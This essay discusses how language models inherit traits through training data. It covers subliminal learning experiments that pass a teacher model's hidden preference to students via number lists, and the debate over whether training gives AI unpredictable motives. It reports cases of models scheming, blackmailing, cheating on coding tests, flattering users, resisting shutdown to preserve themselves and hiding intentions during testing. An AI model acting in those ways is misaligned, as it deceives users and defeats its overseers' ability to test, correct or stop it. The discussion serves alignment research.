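Suppose writers continue a phrase with version A 60% of the time and version B 40% of the time. Editors publish a quarter of the texts with A and three-quarters of those with B. The published amounts are then in proportion to

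A: 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

B: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

so a third of published texts contain A and two-thirds contain B. A model trained on them gets the lowest cross-entropy loss by giving B a probability of two-thirds. It has acquired the editors' preference without seeing a rejected text or having an editor judge its answers. The calculation has the same form as the replicator equation, with the chance of publication in place of fitness.

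Riis's theorem includes Izzo's point about pretraining, that a flexible enough model minimises its loss by reproducing the frequencies in its text. The theorem also covers less flexible models, which get as close to those frequencies as their design allows, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which would take unlimited text and perfect optimisation. It also requires a collection of separate texts, because the frequencies in one very long text can be misleading. A learner passes on the same probabilities only if it writes each version in proportion to its probability. If it always chose the likelier version, it would write B every time, and the next learner would never see A.

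Real models meet these conditions imperfectly, as Izzo's comparison with corpus frequencies showed. The mathematics is also less novel than the word "theorem" may suggest. Riis acknowledges that for a simple table of word sequences it amounts to estimating relative frequencies. The theorem is useful because it separates selection from training, showing that a procedure that only imitates can still acquire the results of selection that happened elsewhere.

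Human writing is a product of selection, because people express things in different ways, later writers copy some of these versions, and some spread better than others. *The natural selection of words* reports training a program to distinguish winning words from losing ones by their features. But some versions survive by chance. *What is human language, when did it evolve* lists drift alongside social selection in its comparison of languages with genes, and a manuscript can be the only one to survive because the others were in a library that burned down.

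Selection also shaped many of the practices that people write about, such as the preparation of manioc. A model can learn such a practice from a description, as a new cook can, without repeating the trials that produced it. Some of a model's content may therefore depend heavily on variation and selection among people, even though training put it into the parameters through calculated steps.

None of this guarantees that the selection favoured truth or kindness. Readers may keep a story because it is frightening, and a publisher may choose a book because it will sell. The theorem applies to these preferences too. Selection also hides failures. Riis points out that publishing only finished proofs helps a learner imitate them but removes the dead ends that could teach it how to search for a proof.

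The standard for selecting text also affects how much structure survives repeated copying. In Riis's theory, if programs publish whatever they generate, the corpus eventually contains no patterns longer than the stretch of text they use to predict the next word. A standard that requires longer patterns, such as valid proofs, can preserve them. This result about standards applies to rules that make better text more likely to appear without completely excluding the rest. It agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that choosing passages for quality preserved structure, while choosing them at random didn't.

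### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from text that contains no apparent trace of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats more often than before, although its training data didn't include the teacher's instruction.

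Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the student and teacher having started with the same parameters. A made-up model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this could happen. Its preference for cats is u, the numbers it writes depend on u + v, and both parameters start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises u to 1, so u + v also becomes 1. A student that starts from zero and is trained to match the teacher's numbers must also reach u + v = 1. Gradient descent raises both parameters equally, to 0.5, so the student acquires half the teacher's preference for cats. If the student had a different design, in which its numbers depended only on v, the same training would leave u at zero and the student would acquire no preference for cats.

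Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss on which the teacher was trained (summarised in Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*). In their experiments, transfer occurred only when the two models shared a starting model or behaved very similarly.

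Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the general instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. The effect therefore can't be only a product of LoRA, though it may still be fragile.

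Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the median gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
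|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting values and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point makes transfer much stronger, but these results show that transfer can happen without one. The results come mostly from small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that made the student worse at predicting text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the larger models Qwen and OLMo.

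The experiment also revealed that some PolyPythias models released as having different starting values actually had the same ones, so Tang and colleagues trained replacements. This mistake may undermine the earlier finding that text order matters slightly more than starting values.

Part of the hidden signal was in how often the teacher chose each number. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a teacher began its answers with each number, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these lists acquired 40–92% of the usual preference in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. The teacher's preference for an animal had evidently changed which numbers it favoured. A person could detect this change by counting but wouldn't connect it with an animal.

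Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait could survive this kind of transfer when it was repeated. They trained three teacher models to prefer owls and started a line of ten students from each, with every student learning only from numbers its predecessor had generated. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts. All the students started as copies of the original model, and the researchers chose two of the three teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers. Other lineages may therefore lose the trait sooner.

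When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions from the start of the conversation, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as their teachers' did. Adding that difference to the original model's activity made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the instructions.

### Cultural learning or genetic copying

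Subliminal learning meets the broad definition of cultural transmission because the student acquires a lasting disposition from another model's output and can pass it on. *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use* contrasts genetic inheritance with learning, in which a learner observes someone's behaviour and infers the hidden disposition behind it. The student in these experiments likewise receives only the teacher's behaviour, in the form of numbers.

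Cultural transmission doesn't require meaningful content either. A child can pick up her parents' accent without anyone intending to teach it, and the accent needn't mean anything. A trait that doesn't show may be cultural or genetic, since people can remember a song they never sing and can carry a gene that has no visible effect.

Subliminal learning is most like genetic inheritance in that it depends on how closely the teacher and student are related. DNA affects an organism only through cells that can use it, and a teacher's numbers have their strongest effect on a student that started with the same parameters. But the teacher's parameters aren't copied into the student, and the trait may change in transmission. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can appear in the student as a different, related one. Copying a model's parameters is much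 closer to genetic inheritance, because the copy receives every trait at once without learning anything.

The explanation based on shared parameters can't apply to human authors, who have no parameters in common with a network. A model could still learn a statistical connection between people's traits and their choice of words, but that would be ordinary learning from a corpus. The stronger effect is a risk when developers train a model on the output of a closely related model, because the new model may acquire an unwanted trait even if they remove every mention of it from that output.

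## What the comparison implies for the argument that training gives unpredictable motives

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with an actress concerns how models portray people. They also have a broader argument, which starts from human evolution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that developers can't expect an AI system to want what they trained it for, since people don't want what natural selection favoured. The argument runs as follows:

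- Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants.
- People came to want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, and pursue them even when this leaves them with fewer descendants.
- Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that caused this mismatch.
- Therefore a model's motives won't match what its developers trained it for.

The book concludes that a model's motives will be unpredictable as well as different from the intended ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". A model's motives could differ from the intended ones and still be predictable, so the two claims need separate support.

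The argument uses evolution as an example but doesn't depend on it. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases the general point as the claim that knowing how selection or training produced a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a version from the book's online resources that doesn't mention evolution. In that version, an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about red barns, but it might instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since liking any of these would get the barn painted. If the evolutionary comparison fails, this argument remains, but without its only example of a process that produced general intelligence.

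Few people dispute that selection favoured reproduction or that people want other things, but how large the mismatch looks depends on how we describe what was selected for. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist, Simplicia, points out that we describe cows as bred for milk, not for "fitness". By the same standard, she argues, selection favoured people who mated, hunted, found allies and avoided disease, and people do want to do most of those things. Similarly, a model motivated by approval would match the description "trained to give answers that raters like" but not "trained to be helpful".

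### Learning within a lifetime

Most critics dispute the claim that training resembles natural selection. Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that a person's learning during life is a much better comparison. Selection shapes desires only indirectly, through genes that affect how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then forms desires from experience. Gradient descent changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, much as learning changes the connections in a brain.

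Pope also thinks that human learning within a lifetime provides better evidence than human evolution. Billions of people have formed values in different circumstances, and psychologists can study them now, whereas our species evolved once, under conditions that biologists still argue about. When he weighed the evidence about how training affects motives, he gave 60% to human learning, 4% to human evolution and 36% to everything else, including experiments on AI. He said he had not considered these weights very deeply, and he later shifted them heavily towards results from machine learning.

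Pope accepts that people don't want exactly what their brains reward, but he denies that motives are unpredictable. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone in their family. Their values are still related to what they have found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't use great power to get rid of them.

One reader replied that evolution covers a far larger range of mental ability. This is a serious objection because Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about what happens when a system becomes much more capable. None of the billions of human lives so far has included a jump from ordinary to superhuman intelligence. Pope's prediction about a powerful dog lover is therefore a reasonable guess about a case that nobody has observed.

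### Pope's calculation

In a later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope estimated how much more a brain learns than a genome does. He was responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with. People who expect one often cite the speed at which human civilisation outran biological evolution. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

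2 × 20 years × 31.6 million seconds a year ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Pope puts this at about 1.2 billion. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it makes about 126,000 updates for every generation of natural selection. He rounds this to say that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The arithmetic is right, but nobody has measured the rate of updates or the fraction that culture preserves. The calculation also treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this is conservative because brains probably learn more efficiently, but one generation can change the frequency of many genes at once. The table shows how much the result depends on these guesses.

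| Share of learning that culture preserves | Culture's advantage if a generation of selection equals 1 brain update | Culture's advantage if it equals 1,000 brain updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times | 126 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 13 times | 0.01 times |

The figure of 100,000 is therefore little more than an illustration. The claim that culture has changed much faster than genes is far more secure, because human technology changed enormously over the past few thousand years while human bodies changed little.

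Pope also overstates the contrast with other animals. He writes that death erases everything an animal has learned, so only genes reach the next generation. A reader objected that some birds teach their young where to find food, and that whales and primates learn from each other. If so, passing on knowledge can't by itself explain why only humans built civilisations, though it might if humans pass on much more knowledge or pass it on more accurately.

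The calculation matters for motives because it shows how little control genes have over learning. Selection makes one small correction while each brain makes over a billion updates, and nothing in the brain's rewards refers to genetic fitness. Pope concludes that we should expect a large mismatch from this process, and that ordinary training avoids it by adjusting the model directly at every step.

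He also rejects the usual description of modern people as ancient people in an unfamiliar environment. Each modern brain starts afresh and learns from modern experience, so he compares ancient and modern people to separate training runs. This is only partly convincing, because although a child learns to love ice cream by eating it, she was born with a liking for sweetness that selection favoured long before ice cream existed.

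A gap between a slow outer process and a fast inner one could also return. Another reader suggested that the AI industry already has one, with training runs as the fast process and competition, in which companies copy whichever methods do best, as the slow one. A model that kept learning after its release would match the human case more closely, because it would change itself much more often than developers corrected it. Pope himself regards systems that repeatedly refine their own training data as riskier, because the feedback could move them away from human values.

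### Raising a child

Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company called Mechanize, also prefer the comparison with human learning, and they argue that you do get what you train for. They liken evolution to training a procedure that then trains a network. If that network develops odd habits, they argue, this is little evidence about how predictable the results of training the network directly would have been. They add that if a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict very reliably that she will think so too.

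The example works well for moral opinions but less well for conduct. Many medieval Christian merchants accepted the Church's ban on usury and still devised contracts that disguised the interest. A model can likewise endorse a rule it doesn't follow, as happened with the charter in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think predicting human text resembles an upbringing. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare a model to someone locked in a box and told to predict a conversation between two extremely alien creatures. The prisoner could become very good at the predictions without becoming friendly. But the prisoner, like the actress, has motives before the task begins, whereas a network may get its motives from the human text.

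### Breeding a dog

Other critics think training most resembles selective breeding, because developers decide what a model encounters and which behaviour to reward. Breeders turned wolves into animals that seldom attack the people they live with. Simplicia expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as loyalty, the dogs would still be roughly loyal once they were cleverer than us.

Doomimir replies with cases where breeding went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate each other's larvae instead of breeding less. When farmers selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. A hen can outdo her neighbours either by laying more or by making them lay less, and the farmers' measure didn't distinguish between the two. Similarly, a model can pass its tests by tampering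 with them if the score doesn't distinguish tampering from doing the task.

Simplicia answers that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. She also points out that developers can give much more detailed instruction than any breeder. Natural selection depends on little more than how many descendants an animal leaves, whereas a training corpus contains billions of examples of what the model should have produced. With so many examples to match, the model is less likely to develop strange motives unnoticed.

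This describes pretraining well, but reinforcement learning less well. If a model works through thousands of steps and receives one reward at the end, that reward carries very little information about which steps its developers wanted. The cases of the hens and insects become more relevant as developers use more training of this kind.

Harms grants that having intelligent designers is an important advantage, because they can anticipate problems, run checks and change their methods, but he doubts that they will anticipate enough. Our ancestors never had to deal with contraceptives, and he thinks almost nothing in current training prepares a model for comparably new technologies. His example is a human mind copied into a computer that then edits itself to want nothing but endless accounting work. People disagree about how an AI should treat such a being, so a model could learn everything in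 the corpus about the question without finding a settled answer.

### Knowing a value and caring about it

According to Pope, selection could never have made people care about genetic fitness as such, because no early human had the concept. Selection requires variation, and since nobody thought about fitness, nobody could have cared about it more than anyone else did. By contrast, a language model at the end of pretraining can explain what people mean by kindness and describe many ways of being kind, so later training might attach its motives to a concept it already has.

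Defenders of the evolutionary argument reply that it is possible to know about a value without caring about it. A biologist who understands genetic fitness still eats ice cream and may decide not to have children. A superhuman AI could likewise understand human values without any reason to act on them.

That is correct, but the biologist is a poor example because she already had a taste for sugar when she learned about fitness, and nobody then rewarded her for eating according to the theory. A model already has the concept when the training that forms the assistant begins. The critics need only claim that training can connect motives to concepts more easily when the concepts already exist, not that knowledge produces motives.

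The shipping experiment supports a limited version of this claim. An existing concept guided what the models learned from ambiguous examples, but a few clear counterexamples could override it.

In the comments on Pope's essay, Nora Belrose and Wei Dai disagreed about what evolution implies for alignment. Belrose argued that genes favour things that people can easily learn to want, such as food, sex and affection, because these provide frequent feedback within a lifetime. People turned out to want them fairly reliably, so she thought alignment should be easy. Dai argued that if fitness was too hard a target and only rough substitutes were achievable, then evolution succeeded by lowering the standard. It also had millions or billions of attempts, in which a failure carried little risk of global catastrophe. Developers of a very powerful system might not get as many.

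Dai also asked how rewards within a lifetime could explain people like the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cares about the distant future. Belrose answered that thousands of years of cultural change made such goals possible, and that developers could pass them on by training models to imitate the human thinking behind them. This supports the cultural comparison, because culture can give a learner goals that neither its genes nor its own rewards specified. But as Dai mentioned, even professional philosophers disagree about what it means to do what is right, so developers can't assume that a model will learn the version they intended.

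### The genome's narrow channel

Both sides accept that natural selection works through a small genome while gradient descent adjusts every parameter, yet they draw opposite conclusions. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives the size of the genome as 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds, so it can store 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 million bytes

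The human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 1,080 times as much as the genome. Stored bytes are a crude measure of useful information, but the difference is very large.

Barnett and colleagues infer that training gives developers much finer control than natural selection has. A genome contains nothing that a person learns during her life, so selection can affect her motives only roughly and indirectly. Gradient descent can correct the parameters that contributed to a particular mistake, so the trained model should match the training examples more closely.

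Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a model is under less pressure to be sincere than our ancestors were. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a small genome couldn't contain a complete guide to lying, and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie would be safe. Genes that made people really care about their friends were a simpler way to get the same benefit. Gradient descent can give a model an enormous number of separate conversational habits, so the model could learn to sound friendly in every familiar situation without any general concern for people.

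An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a motive to be honest takes 30 fewer bits to specify than a policy of being honest except when a lie would go unnoticed. If every extra bit halves the chance that a learner settles on a solution, the honest motive is favoured by

2³⁰ ≈ 1 billion to 1

If every ten extra bits halve the chance, the advantage is only 2³, or 8 to 1. A modest reward for undetected lies could then reverse it.

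The two inferences are compatible, because finer control is a reason to expect a model to behave well in situations like those in its training, while a weaker preference for simple solutions is a reason to doubt that it will do so elsewhere. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it favours them to some extent, while Simplicia thinks that neural networks generalise only because of this preference.

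Training on human writing also changes which solutions are simple. A pretrained model can already represent an honest person, so post-training may need to specify little more than which character the assistant is. An honest character could then be simpler to specify than a long list of friendly habits, but the same writing makes a convincing swindler almost as easy to specify.

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide some evidence that models learn general traits and some that they learn separate habits. Training on insecure code changed models' behaviour on unrelated subjects, which is hard to explain if they learn only separate habits. But some models misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data, which is what separate habits would produce. Yudkowsky and Soares made what they call a wild guess that models from 2024 were mostly vast collections of fairly shallow patterns,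 partly because Llama 3.1 could carry out only about 500 sequential steps before producing its next token. They acknowledged in August 2025 that newer models seemed less shallow. A model can also carry out longer sequences by writing down its reasoning and continuing from it.

They also think evolution would almost certainly produce different results if it ran again from something like a jellyfish. By contrast, repeated training runs of the same language model produced broadly similar abilities, though the researchers didn't measure motives.

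### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misconduct as evidence for strange motives: scheming and blackmail by Claude Opus 4, several models' willingness in an invented scenario to let a person die to preserve themselves, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, flattery by ChatGPT, and conversations that drove users into delusion or suicide. They think these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. For example, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a real person.

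Barnett and colleagues are right that none of this behaviour would be surprising in a novel about people. But human-looking misconduct is only weak evidence of human motives, because a system that learned to act from human writing would probably misbehave in recognisably human ways whatever its motives were. If it blackmailed someone, for example, it would probably do so in good English, with threats that work on people.

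"Alien" can also mean either that a motive is unlike ours or that nobody could have predicted it. Flattery is unsurprising in a model trained on users' approval, as is cheating in one rewarded for passing tests. Harms lists other habits that training may have turned into drives, such as ending every response with a question, assuming that the current year is the year of training, and getting people to press the "like" button. It would be odd for a person to care about these for their own sake, but someone who knew how the model was trained might have predicted them.

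Tests could help to separate human motives from by-products of reward, as they could for self-preservation. The table suggests tests for three other cases.

| Misconduct | Possible human motive | Possible by-product of training | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | Wanting credit for little effort | Wanting tests to pass | Does the model tamper with tests whose results nobody will see? |
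| Flattery | Wanting to be liked | Wanting to receive words of approval | Does it prefer insincere praise to a user who is pleased but says nothing? |
| Encouraging delusions | Wanting a devoted follower | Wanting long, intense conversations | Does it do the same when it knows it is talking to a simple program? |

A single answer from a model would be weak evidence, because the model might be playing a character or might guess what the test is for. Researchers would learn more by also varying the reward and the training corpus, one at a time. If flattery changes with the reward, it is probably a by-product of reward, but if it changes with the corpus, the model probably inherited it from people.

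Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory of alien drives can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misconduct as evidence for it, but regard friendly behaviour as very weak evidence against it, since developers train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. We trust the colleague because we have a lot of experience with people and know they rarely poison each other, but we don't have that kind of experience with superhuman AI.

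They are right, however, that a theory of current training methods should make predictions about current models. Their own theory doesn't do this well either, because people have been generous, murderous, honest and corrupt, so almost any behaviour is consistent with "human drives". Either side would have a better case if it predicted which motives a given corpus and reward would produce, and how often.

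### What a learner brings to its culture

If training resembles an upbringing, it matters that children aren't blank slates. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the book's supplement, discusses why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on his toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction arose as a by-product when our ancestors used their own brains to predict other people. A child is therefore already inclined to feel some of what others feel before anyone teaches her about kindness.

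A reader of Pope's 2022 essay imagined a snake with human intelligence that grows up among people and attends chemistry classes. Pope agreed that it would probably come to value very different things from a human with the same experiences, because its brain would reward different things. He added that his 4% measured how much evolution helps in predicting AI, not how much of human values comes from genes. But his concession about the snake weakens the comparison between training and upbringing. A girl who learns that lending at interest is wrong may care about the lesson partly because she wants her parents' love and fears disgrace, and the lesson didn't teach her that desire or that fear.

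A language model begins with random numbers instead of these drives. It therefore lacks the inborn basis for sympathy, but it also lacks any inborn pleasure in revenge or humiliating a rival. Developers, unlike parents, choose what takes the place of those drives. This advantage can help only if they choose well and can tell whether a reward is having the effect they intended.

The cultural comparison doesn't imply that a model will be good, either. An upbringing that reliably teaches a ban on usury could teach contempt for a neighbouring people just as reliably. Harms observes that if slaveholders had trained an AI on their own approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery. Human writing is full of cruelty and deceit, often described in enough detail to imitate. If motives come from this material, developers have better grounds for predicting which kinds of misconduct are possible,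 but they still have to prevent them.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans. They note that most people, like most chatbots, aren't wildly antisemitic. This is reassuring about ordinary conversations with ordinary systems, but much less so about a system with far more power than any person, because people who seemed decent have behaved terribly once nobody could stop them.

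### How human-like safe motives need to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, thinks both sides may be paying too much attention to whether a model's motives are human. He finds it plausible that current methods will produce somewhat alien motives. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for catastrophe also requires that such a system prefer a world that is worthless by human standards and be able to bring it about.

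Carlsmith traces this reasoning to an older idea, that an AI must have exactly the right values because even a small error in them becomes disastrous when a powerful enough system acts on those values. This would be a good reason to worry about an AI that ruled the universe, and Carlsmith wouldn't trust a human in that position either. But developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and such assistants may not need perfect values.

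He compares AIs with unfamiliar motives to programs that classify images. People can construct a picture of a gorilla that such a program labels a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The program doesn't see as we do, yet it can classify most new photographs well. Similarly, an AI with unfamiliar motives will behave strangely in some new situations, but those may not be the situations that matter, and the strange behaviour may not be an attempt to seize power.

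One difficulty with the comparison is that photographs aren't usually chosen to exploit the program's weaknesses, whereas a system that considers a huge number of plans to find the one that scores best may find exactly the cases where its values are wrong. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, but he hopes that some safe motives will avoid it by working as limits on action rather than as quantities to maximise. An honest person, for example, refuses to lie even when one lie now would prevent her from telling five later, and she doesn't search for the most honest sentence possible. Similarly, an AI might refuse to resist being shut down, and might refuse an immoral order without undermining its developers' attempts to retrain it.

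None of this makes safety easy. Power and continued operation are useful for many goals, so an AI that cares about long-term results may have a reason to evade its limits. If it hides its intentions during tests, developers can't rely on the results to predict its later behavior. Harms thinks early signs of the problem have already appeared, such as an automated research system that altered its own environment to get more time. In December 2025, Carlsmith said he hadn't yet seen a model reason that it should take over because its values were alien, and he counted this as some evidence against the theory. Harms thinks an AI's first thoughts of taking over will probably sound benevolent instead, for example that it needs more influence to help everyone.

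Human-like motives could even make some safety measures harder to maintain. Developers copy a model, test it in deceptive scenarios, retrain it when they dislike its behaviour and shut it down. A person would have good reason to object to this treatment, and Carlsmith notes that a model with a human-like character might react as a person would. A less human attitude, such as indifference to being replaced, could be safer here, but human writing rarely describes it, so developers would have to teach it deliberately.
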